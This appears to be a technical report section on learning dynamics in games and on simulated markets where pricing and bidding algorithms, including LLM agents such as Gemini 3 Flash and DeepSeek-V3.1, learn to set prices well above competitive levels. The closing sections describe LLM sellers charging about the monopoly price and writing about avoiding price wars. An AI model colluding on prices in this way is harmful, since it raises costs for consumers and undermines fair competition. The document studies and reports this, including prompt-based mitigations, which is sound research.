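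The players can't pull each other back to the equilibrium from every nearby starting point either. If every point in a small cloud around the equilibrium led to it at the usual exponential rate, the cloud would lose volume. But the volume changes at a rate equal to the sum of the players' reactions to their own deviations, which is zero here. In this game each player can react only to the deviation of the next player in the ring, and if all of them react, some deviations grow. Under plain gradient ascent, they grow like e^(t/2) with time t.

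Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, similarly explain the result by noting that a player can't distinguish its game from nearby games in which it should play a different strategy.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that respond smoothly to the players' current strategies and don't depend on the time or on earlier play. Small deviations from equilibrium have to die out exponentially, and the same rule has to work in every game close to the original one.

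The theorem holds even when each player sees the others' exact strategies and knows its own payoff function completely. That is more information than any feedback in the table provides, so more precise feedback can't avoid the result. The theorem also doesn't assume that players are rational or even that they try to raise their payoffs.

Uncoupled rules can also fail when the equilibrium is in pure strategies. In a two-player example from the same paper, each player picks a point in a disk and wants to be close to a target that depends on the other's choice. Near the centre, the target is twice the other player's position. If both players are 0.1 to the right of the centre, each wants to be at 0.2, so they drive each other outwards. Further out, the target is also rotated, which leaves the centre as the only equilibrium. This equilibrium is strict, but no uncoupled rule of this kind converges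 to equilibrium in all nearby games.

The usual justification of equilibrium is that players are in equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and each other's strategies and choose best replies. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the same knowledge isn't enough for players to reach equilibrium.

### Searching at random with a little memory

Players who randomise could try combinations of actions until they reach an equilibrium and then stop, but no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether its own action is a best response. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that this search works if players remember two rounds, but can fail if they remember only one.

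Their counterexample for one round of memory is matching pennies with a third option:

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Pass | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to pass. Suppose the first player shows heads and the second passes. The first player earns 1 and can't do better. In another game, with the same payoffs for the first player but different ones for the second, this pair of actions is the only pure equilibrium. The first player can't tell the two games apart, so a rule that works in every game must keep the first player at heads. In the original game, a player whose opponent passes always earns 1 and so never moves. When neither player passes, only one of them can move. The players therefore never both pass unless they start that way.

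Each player remembers the last two rounds. If no one changed actions between those rounds and a player's own action is a best reply to the others', the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses an action at random. When no one changes actions, all players test the same combination at once. If it is an equilibrium, they play it forever. If not, at least one player chooses at random again. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

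Players who don't know each other's goals can take a long time to reach equilibrium. If n players have two actions each and there is a single pure equilibrium, they have to play it twice in a row by chance, which takes roughly 4^n rounds. That is about a million rounds for ten players and a trillion for twenty.

The randomness isn't necessary. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, give deterministic uncoupled rules that use three rounds of memory to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Two rounds are enough if every player has at least four actions, but one round is never enough for deterministic players.

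For mixed equilibria, the 2006 rule has players look for a block of K rounds that they have just played twice. Each player checks whether how often they played each action in that block is nearly a best reply to the others' frequencies, and if so keeps repeating the block. In matching pennies, a block of 40 rounds is long enough to guarantee that neither player could gain more than 0.2 by changing strategy. Each round has four possible pairs of actions, so repeating a block of 40 rounds by chance takes about 4^40 rounds, or 10^24.

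### Testing for regret without seeing the opponent

Players in Foster and Young's *Regret testing* (2006) need even less information. They see only their own payoffs and may not know that they have an opponent.

Foster and Young describe a player who follows one mixed strategy for a period, but occasionally picks an action uniformly at random instead. At the end of the period, the player compares its average payoff from the mixed strategy with its average payoff from each action it tried at random. If some action did better than the mixed strategy by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

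In matching pennies, suppose each player chooses among 11 strategies, with chances of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and is satisfied if switching to always heads or always tails would gain at most 0.1 per round. Of the 121 pairs of strategies, only (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both players. If each player tests a random side of the coin in 2% of rounds, a period of 100,000 rounds gives about 1,000 test plays of each side, enough to estimate its payoff to within about 0.03. The players have at most one chance in 121 per period of landing on the right pair, so the search takes at least 12 million rounds on average.

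Once the players are near equilibrium, they usually stay there. Estimation errors sometimes make a satisfied player change strategy, but with long days and suitable tolerances, the players take much longer to leave equilibrium than to find it again. Foster and Young prove that in every finite two-player game, the parameters can be set so that at any sufficiently late time the players are within ε of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility results do not apply to this rule because the players' behaviour depends on the outcome of earlier random draws, and because they only have to be near equilibrium most of the time.

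### Trial and error

If a game has a pure equilibrium, players don't need the statistics. In a simpler method, each player repeats its action, occasionally tries another, and keeps the new one if it gives a higher payoff. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of actions, some sequence of improvements by one player at a time ends in a pure equilibrium. In these games, according to slides by Peyton Young published by Brookings (2016), players who use this method and experiment rarely enough play an equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of rounds, where ε is the rate at which they experiment.

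The method can mislead players in other games, because a player's payoff can change when that player has done nothing new. *Learning by trial and error* (Young, 2009) addresses this by giving each player a mood. A content player repeats its usual action and occasionally experiments. If its payoff rises when it hasn't experimented, it becomes hopeful, and if the improvement lasts, it raises its expectations. If its payoff falls, it waits to see whether the drop lasts. If it does, the player becomes discontent and chooses at random until it settles again. It is more likely to settle after a high payoff. The rule leads to equilibrium play in every game that has a pure equilibrium and generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without coincidental ties.

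The players never stop experimenting. If ten players each experiment in 1% of rounds, at least one of them does so in nearly 10% of rounds.

### Why payoff-only players can't simply stop

Players who see only their own payoffs have to do some experimenting. A player who has settled on an action can't tell whether another action has become better, because the other players may have changed their behaviour since it last tried that action. If it stops testing, it may get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium, but if it continues, it will keep moving away from an equilibrium even after reaching one.

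Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in almost all games that have one. Completely uncoupled rules can, however, reach approximate equilibria. Players can keep testing other actions there, because a strategy that gives a small probability to a bad action can still be within ε of a best reply.

Hart and Mas-Colell's players didn't know each other's goals, but two rounds of memory were enough for exact convergence when they saw each other's actions and knew their own payoff functions. Not knowing each other's goals is therefore not the only obstacle to exact convergence in Babichenko's theorem.

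The number of players matters too. If best replies are always unique, two players can find a pure equilibrium with one round of memory, but three players generally can't. The rule for mixed equilibria needs longer blocks with more players. In the earlier calculation, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and two actions each, three players need blocks of 60 rounds instead of 40. If they use shorter blocks, the frequencies they can produce may not include an approximate equilibrium, and the search may never end. But as Talebi (2013) notes in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, a completely uncoupled player doesn't know how many others there are. Foster and Young report that Germano and Lugosi extended regret testing to generic games with more players, but in 2006 they left open whether it works in all games with more players.

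### Adding a forecast

Another way around the 2003 theorem is to keep the rules deterministic but let players remember something besides their strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who see the payoff of each of their actions and also track a lagging average of those payoffs. The players use the difference between the current payoffs and the average to estimate the trend, then act on the payoffs they expect a little later. In discrete time, with suitable settings, this is the same as optimism.

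In the ring game, forecasting can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. Suppose the players look ahead by one unit of time and their average catches up with the payoffs at a rate of 10. Solving the equations near the equilibrium shows that the players converge if the payoff for differing from the next player is between about 0.50 and 1.65. Below this range the forecast is too weak to stop the spiral, and above it the players move too fast for the average to keep up.

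Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, some higher-order rule converges to it from nearby, and the same rule works in slightly different games. But every such rule fails in some game with a unique equilibrium. Their example is the ring game with rescaled payoffs. So players need to know something about the game to choose a rule that works, and even with such a rule they would have to start close enough to the equilibrium.

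Some mixed equilibria aren't worth stabilising, such as the one in which the two drivers at the crossing each go 10% of the time. Toonsi and Shamma show that in games of this type, with two pure equilibria and one mixed one, players can converge to the mixed one only if their learning rule is itself unstable, which makes the rule a poor model of how anyone learns.

| Rule | What a player uses | Where it works | What it achieves |
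|---|---|---|---|
| Search with two rounds of memory | own payoff function, everyone's actions | games with a pure equilibrium | reaches it and stays |
| Regret testing | own payoffs | two-player finite games | near equilibrium most of the time |
| Trial and error | own payoffs | generic games with a pure equilibrium | equilibrium in most rounds |
| Higher-order gradient play | payoff of each of its actions | depends on the settings | converges from nearby |

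### How much the players have to tell each other

The search methods are slow, and any method that works in all games must be slow in some of them. Players who don't initially know each other's payoffs can learn about them only by observing play. A round in which n players each choose one of two actions reveals at most n bits. If finding an equilibrium requires the players to exchange B bits about their payoffs, it takes at least B/n rounds under any learning rule.

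Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, prove that for some fixed ε > 0, there are games with n players and two actions each in which the players must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits to find a strategy profile within ε of equilibrium. This remains true even if a small fraction of the players may behave arbitrarily. For two players with N actions each, the lower bound is N^ε bits. Hart and Mansour had shown in 2010 that finding exact equilibria can take exponentially many bits in n, but the approximate case had remained open.

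The bound holds even if each player knows its own payoff function completely, can randomise and can do unlimited calculation. It also holds if players spend the opening rounds signalling their payoffs to each other through their actions. Full gradient feedback can't help players beat the bound, because a player who knows its own payoff function and sees the others' strategies can already calculate its gradient.

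Checking an equilibrium, by contrast, is easy, because each player only has to say whether it is satisfied. The proof exploits this difference by hiding the equilibrium at the end of a long path:

1. The path runs through a network with exponentially many points. Someone who can only ask about one point at a time needs exponentially many questions to find an end.
2. Two parties share the description of the path. For each point, one holds a long table and the other holds the position in the table where the answer is, so neither can follow the path alone.
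3. A continuous function f encodes the path, in such a way that any point that f leaves almost unchanged reveals an end of the path.
4. In the game, one player earns more the closer its point x is to the other's point y, and the other earns more the closer y is to f(x). At equilibrium both points are nearly the same and f hardly moves them, so the players have found an end of the path. Further payoffs reward the players for announcing the pieces of information needed to calculate f.

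The bound doesn't show how many rounds real players need, because the constant ε is small and Babichenko and Rubinstein don't calculate it. If the number of bits were 2^(n/10), for example, 100 players would need about 1,000 bits and 1,000 players about 10^30. It is also a worst-case bound, proved with games built to be difficult. If two players with N actions each accept an outcome where either could still gain up to about 0.38 by switching strategies (with payoffs between 0 and 1), a number of bits polynomial in log N is enough. Correlated equilibria, which players with low swap regret approach, also take far less communication, with a number of bits polynomial in n.

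### Why zero-sum and monotone games escape

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, so the ring game's method of changing one player's payoffs while keeping another's fixed is impossible. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) shows that each player can solve a linear program to find a strategy that guarantees it the value of the game, and that any two such strategies form an equilibrium, so the players don't need to communicate.

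The drivers at the crossing can't be sure of reaching equilibrium, even if each knows the other's payoffs. If each driver picks the equilibrium that lets them go first, the two crash. This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because any combination of the players' equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium.

Players in monotone games may know nothing about each other's payoffs. In the Cournot market where the price is 12 minus total output, two firms without costs each produce 4 at equilibrium. If the second firm's unit cost rises to 3, the first firm produces 5 and the second produces 2. So the first firm's equilibrium output depends on a cost it can't see, just as player 2's strategy in the ring depends on player 1's payoffs.

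But the first firm can work out what to produce from the rival's output. It should produce 4 units if the rival produces 4, and 5 if the rival produces 2, whatever the rival's cost. If it mistakenly produces 5 when the rival produces 4, it can therefore correct this without knowing that cost. In the ring, however, player 2 is indifferent between heads and tails when player 3 tosses a fair coin, so its own payoffs give it no reason to return to playing heads with probability 0.5.

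A clear best reply isn't enough, as the game on the disk shows. The players' reactions also must not amplify each other, which monotonicity guarantees. In a monotone game, multiplying each player's move by the change in its gradient and adding the results gives at most zero. The ring game fails this test. Suppose player 1's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and player 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while player 3's stays the same. Player 1's gain from heads over tails rises from 0 to 0.2, so player 1 contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Player 2 contributes nothing because its gradient hasn't changed, and player 3 contributes nothing because it hasn't moved, so the total is +0.02.

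### Inferring goals from play

If the players do reach an equilibrium, an observer might hope to work out what they want from what they do. Suppose two players each toss fair coins forever. All of the following payoffs are consistent with the first player's behaviour, because heads and tails earn the same on average against a fair coin. Each column gives the first player's coin and then the second's:

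| What the first player might want | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To match | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| To differ | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The other to show heads | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More observation can't distinguish between payoffs that are consistent with the same strategies. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, therefore ask how many rounds an observer needs to estimate the whole set of such payoffs. The observer sees only the players' actions, and the players use the same equilibrium strategies in every round.

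If the equilibrium is exact, no number of rounds is enough in the worst case for an observer to determine what the players' strategies imply about their payoffs. Suppose the second player always plays column 1. If the first player always plays row 2, then row 2 must be at least as good for them as row 1. But if they play row 1 with a probability of one in a thousand, the two rows must be equally good, which is a much narrower conclusion. An observer would need about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing row 1 at least once, and the probability of row 1 could be far smaller than one in a thousand.

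The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some known probability π. Leaving out constants, the observer then needs about

log(1/δ)/π + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²

rounds, where n is the number of actions per player, ε the error in the payoffs and δ the chance of failure. With two actions, π = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, finding out which actions the players use takes about 300 rounds, and estimating how often they use them takes about 5 million.

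Estimation also works when the players are only within α of equilibrium, but the number of rounds it needs grows like 1/α, so it can take longer when the players are closer to equilibrium.

Play outside equilibrium can reveal more. If the second player starts showing heads 60% of the time and the first responds by showing heads more often, the first player probably wants to match. Barbara and colleagues cite work in which a defender learns about attackers by testing how they respond to different strategies. They also cite a study that estimates how much bidders value an item by assuming they learn with low regret. Both approaches depend on assumptions about how the other side learns or responds. Barbara and colleagues also warn that strategies trained on inferred payoffs can do arbitrarily badly in the real game.

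### Equilibrium can be bad for everyone

Suppose each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 2. Each earns 1 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other earns 2. In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, refusing always earns a player 1 more than giving, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to refuse.

The game is easy for learners because it is monotone, has a potential, and has a strict equilibrium. If two players see their gradients, start by giving half the time, and use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, they give less than 0.01% of the time after 100 rounds. Each earns about 7 points in total along the way. With a step size of 0.01, they take ten times as long and earn about 70 points each.

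In games with several pure equilibria, the learning rule can influence which one the players reach. Young and Pradelski's *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* describes a completely uncoupled rule that selects an efficient pure equilibrium in generic games with at least one pure equilibrium. The rule can't help here because refusing is the only equilibrium.

Low regret doesn't guarantee high payoffs either. If two players give in for all 100 rounds, each earns 100 points but has a regret of 100, because refusing every time against an opponent who always gives in would have earned 200. If both always refuse, they earn nothing and have no regret.

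## Does feedback change what pricing and bidding algorithms do in simulated markets?

Two shops that sell the same product face a similar dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but if both keep undercutting, neither makes any profit. Economists have simulated such markets with learning algorithms as the sellers. When the algorithms learn only from the prices they charge, prices can settle far above the competitive level.

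Most of these experiments use Q-learning. The algorithm stores a value for each price and usually charges the price with the highest value. After each round, it moves the stored value of the price it charged a fraction α of the way towards the profit it made. Versions that account for future rounds add the discounted value of future profits to that profit before updating.

### Updating one price or all prices

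*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two sellers of an identical product that costs 2 per unit. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, split evenly if the prices are equal, and pay at most 10. Each seller chooses from 100 prices, and the highest equilibrium price is 2.13. The sellers have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profits, and α is 0.1. The stored values start at random between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so each seller tries many prices before it settles.

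The experiment varies only how sellers update their estimates of what each price earns. In one version, a seller updates only the estimate for the price it charged, which is payoff-only feedback. In the other, it sees the rival's price, works out what every price would have earned, and updates all its estimates. In this report's terms, the second version gives the seller a noisy gradient.

| Updating | Median final price, 100 runs | Lowest final price | Rounds to settle |
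|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 8.34 | 5.06 | about 4,600 |
| All prices | 2.13 | 2.13 | about 105 |

### Why high prices last without punishment

Suppose both sellers charge 8, so each earns (8 − 2)/2 = 3 per round. Either could earn 5.9 by charging 7.9. But a seller may have tried 7.9 earlier, when its rival was charging less, and sold nothing. If the stored value of 7.9 started at 15, sixteen such rounds reduced it to 15 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 2.8. That is below 3, so the seller never tries 7.9 again and never finds out that it is now the better price. If both sellers' stored values for every other price are also below 3, both charge 8 forever.

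When its rival charges 8, a seller that updates the values of all prices raises the value of 7.9 to 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 5.9 ≈ 3.1, and it undercuts the rival in the next round.

The same arithmetic may explain why the sellers settle at high prices. Both can stay at a price of 8, where each earns 3, once the values of all other prices are below 3. To stay at a price of 3, where each earns 0.5, they need all other values to be below 0.5, which takes about 33 unsuccessful tries of a price whose value started at 15. As the values fall, the sellers are therefore likely to get stuck at a high price first.

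The sellers have no memory, so neither can threaten the other. Asker and colleagues prove that if sellers ignore the future and update their estimated value of every price, they can settle only at an equilibrium. If they update only the estimate for the price they charged, they can settle at any price, depending on their starting estimates.

These sellers have no guarantee of low regret. At a price of 8, each has regret of about 2.9 per round, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. EXP3, which uses importance weighting to make up for rarely trying a price, cannot have expected regret that grows this fast over a long game. The convergence rates for payoff-only learners in earlier sections assume algorithms that keep exploring enough, so they don't apply to these sellers.

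### More sellers, more exploration and a little economics

Competition helps. In 1,000 runs for each number of sellers, those who updated only the price they charged ended up as follows:

| Sellers | Runs that ended above the highest equilibrium price | Median final price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 8.39 |
| 3 | 71.5% | 2.84 |
| 4 | 19.9% | 2.13 |
| 5 | 12.1% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.03 |

More exploration can lower prices, but not always to the competitive level. Asker and colleagues simulated two sellers that tried random prices with decreasing probability for 10,000 rounds and then stopped exploring. The median final price was 8.03 with the least exploration and 4.15 with the most, when sellers were still choosing at random about 40% of the time in round 10,000. Prices may have stayed high partly because the sellers learned from each other's random prices. Against a rival that picks a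 price uniformly between 0 and 10, the most profitable price is 6, so a seller that explores at the same time as its rival learns to charge too much. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites experiments in which Q-learning sellers did price competitively when they explored enough.

Using the fact that demand falls as the price rises works better. A seller that sells nothing at 5 can infer that it would have sold nothing at 6 either, and lower its estimate of the value of 6 without trying it. With this rule, final prices were between 2.03 and 3.84, and the sellers settled at least ten times as fast. They received the same feedback as before, so how much a payoff-only learner can infer about untried prices depends partly on what it assumes about the market.

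### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, find a similar effect in auctions. Two Q-learning bidders compete for an item worth 1 to each, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's. In equilibrium, both bid 0.95 in either format. Each run lasts a million auctions.

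| Auction | What bidders learn | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | own payoff | 1,000 | average revenue 0.95 |
| First-price | own payoff | 1,000 | average revenue 0.24 |
| First-price | own payoff and the lowest bid that would have won | 500 | bids close to equilibrium, mostly 0.90 |

The low bids in first-price auctions come from a cycle. If both bidders bid 0.30, each earns 0.35 per auction on average. If one raises its bid to 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65, while the other stops winning and eventually raises its bid too. Now each earns only 0.325. Their estimates for 0.30 still reflect its earlier, higher payoff, so they drift back to it. A bidder that is told the lowest winning bid can calculate that 0.30 would now lose every auction, so it lowers its estimate for 0.30 and has no reason to return.

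In second-price auctions, a bidder who wins at 0.95 pays the same as if it had won at 0.35, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz also test auctions in which the winner pays a mix of both bids. The closer the rules are to a second-price auction, the more often bidders reach equilibrium. In a run of 100 million first-price auctions, bids were still low most of the time even though bidders never stopped exploring.

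When Google moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid they would have needed to win. The simulations suggest that this feedback should raise bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz caution that it could lower them if bidders used algorithms that remember recent bids, because these algorithms could learn to take turns winning.

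Later simulations show that the low bids depend on the algorithm's details. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the bids depended on the initial Q-values, and a Q-learner bid significantly more when its opponent used EXP3. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that the auction format had almost no effect on revenue when bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions with contextual bandits, which take the circumstances of each auction into account, but less with budget-pacing algorithms.

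### Sellers that remember past prices

The best-known experiment, in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), predates both of these. It gives two Q-learning sellers of similar but not identical products a one-round memory. Each seller has 15 possible prices, discounts future profits by 5% per round, and stores a value for each price after every possible pair of prices from the previous round, 3,375 values in all. The sellers see each other's prices, which is payoff-plus-actions feedback, but they use this information only to choose which stored values to consult, not to work out what other prices would have earned.

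Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. The sellers' average profit was 70% to 90% of the way from the equilibrium profit to the monopoly profit. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment. As support, they report that sellers with no memory or no interest in the future earned profits close to the competitive level.

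This seems to conflict with the results of Asker and colleagues, whose memoryless, short-sighted sellers charged very high prices. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Calvano and colleagues' sellers start by choosing at random and explore for a long time. In Asker and colleagues' main experiment, sellers explore only by working through their optimistic starting values. The products in Calvano and colleagues' market also differ enough that a small price cut doesn't win every customer.

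Asker and colleagues also ran a version with memory and a 5% discount. The median price was 10, the monopoly price, for sellers that updated only the price charged, and 6.25 for sellers that updated all prices. The highest equilibrium price in this version was about 2.5, so better feedback lowered prices but no longer made them competitive. A seller can calculate what a price cut would earn today, but it never sees how the rival would respond, so its estimate of future earnings can stay wrong indefinitely.

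### Is it punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Prices averaged 67% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price. The response to a forced price cut was the same as before, and a single cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze the strategies and calculated each seller's best response to its partner. Switching to that response would have raised a seller's earnings by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. The sellers also responded to a forced price increase with the same drop and recovery as they did to a forced cut. When sellers from different pairs met with learning switched off, prices fell to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. The researchers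 conclude that high prices last because the sellers never try the profitable deviations, as also happens in Asker and colleagues' simpler market.

At the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, the original sellers took 850,000 rounds on average to converge. That is nearly ten months if sellers change prices every 30 seconds, and over 2,300 years if they change them once a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem but point out that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation, but the rematching results suggest that what it learns there may not carry over to a new competitor.

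Other settings also affect the results. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 without training for longer, the average fell from 64% to 23%. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learning sellers colluded more when they changed prices simultaneously than when they changed them at independent times.

### Algorithms with regret guarantees

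*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of the theory because many of its algorithms have regret guarantees. Two sellers of an identical product choose among 21 prices between 0.10, the unit cost, and 0.36, the most buyers will pay. Equilibrium prices are 0.126 or lower. Seven algorithms play each other and themselves for 10 million rounds, with ten runs per pairing. Some use the rival's price to calculate what every price would have earned, and the others use only their own profit.

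| Algorithms in the market | Rounds until the price stays competitive |
|---|---|
| Both use the rival's price | at most 10,000 |
| One uses the rival's price | median 50,000 |
| Neither uses the rival's price | median 600,000, up to several million |

Here feedback mostly affects speed, as the theory predicts. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended at competitive prices. The exception paired PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with one that does use the rival's price.

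A regret guarantee alone does not ensure competitive prices. UCB charges the price with the highest average profit so far, plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. It has low regret when payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but they don't when the rival is also learning. When two UCB sellers competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling. This is probably because two copies of a deterministic algorithm receive the same profits and so always charge the same price, which makes the highest price appear best. Even low ordinary regret against arbitrary opponents allows coarse correlated equilibria with high prices. Low swap regret prevents this by limiting each seller's profit to the margin of a single price step. EXP3 has only the ordinary guarantee, but *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that it reaches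 Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition.

### When experiments move together

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) shows that less extreme correlation has a similar effect. Its sellers vary their prices slightly, estimate how demand responds, and move towards the price that looks most profitable. If rivals tend to raise their prices at the same time, a seller loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. A seller that can't see this underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and charges too much.

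Firms can settle below the Nash equilibrium output even when their perturbations are only partly correlated. In a duopoly where each unit earns 9 minus total output, firms that always raise and cut output together settle at 2.25 units each, instead of the equilibrium 3. If their perturbations have correlation ρ, each settles at 9/(3 + ρ), which is about 2.57 when ρ = 0.5.

Under certain conditions on demand, the sellers in Light and Wang's model converge at a rate of T^(-1/2) in mean squared error. They reach the Nash equilibrium if they see all rival prices or if their price experiments are independent. Otherwise they converge to a different point at the same rate. Seeing only some rivals' prices can push prices below the Nash level. Light and Wang give several reasons why experiments might be correlated without any agreement between sellers, such as repricing software that updates many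 shops on the same schedule.

### Language models as sellers

With language models, more information can raise prices. Bichler and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 3 Flash sell similar products for 300 rounds, choosing a new price each round after seeing a list of recent prices and profits. When they could see each other's prices, they charged about the monopoly price. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the list with a summary roughly halved the markup over the equilibrium price. When both changes were made and each model chose a probability distribution over prices only every 50 rounds, the markup fell to 13% of the monopoly markup. Results varied widely across the five runs of each version.

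The models' notes suggest an explanation. Models that saw rival prices often wrote about avoiding price wars, while those that saw only summaries of their own results wrote about which prices had sold well. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how a model chooses. In a market with two differently configured models, hiding the rival's price from one reduced the average market price from 0.356 to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. Each figure comes from a single run.

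Slow learning can also reduce a seller's profit when its rival adapts quickly. In 2,000 rounds against EXP3, UCB and two other algorithms that use only their own profits, a language model that updated its prices every 25 rounds earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. A different version, which chose a price every round, did less well against algorithms that use the rival's price. One of these, coin betting, earned 71% of the combined profit against it over 300 rounds.

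Instructions, like feedback, affect the prices that LLM agents set. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to partly reproduce a study that Fish and colleagues had run with GPT-4. One prompt led to significantly higher prices than another, though not as close to the monopoly price as in the original study. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the high prices but did not eliminate them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, found that telling the models to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the equilibrium price.
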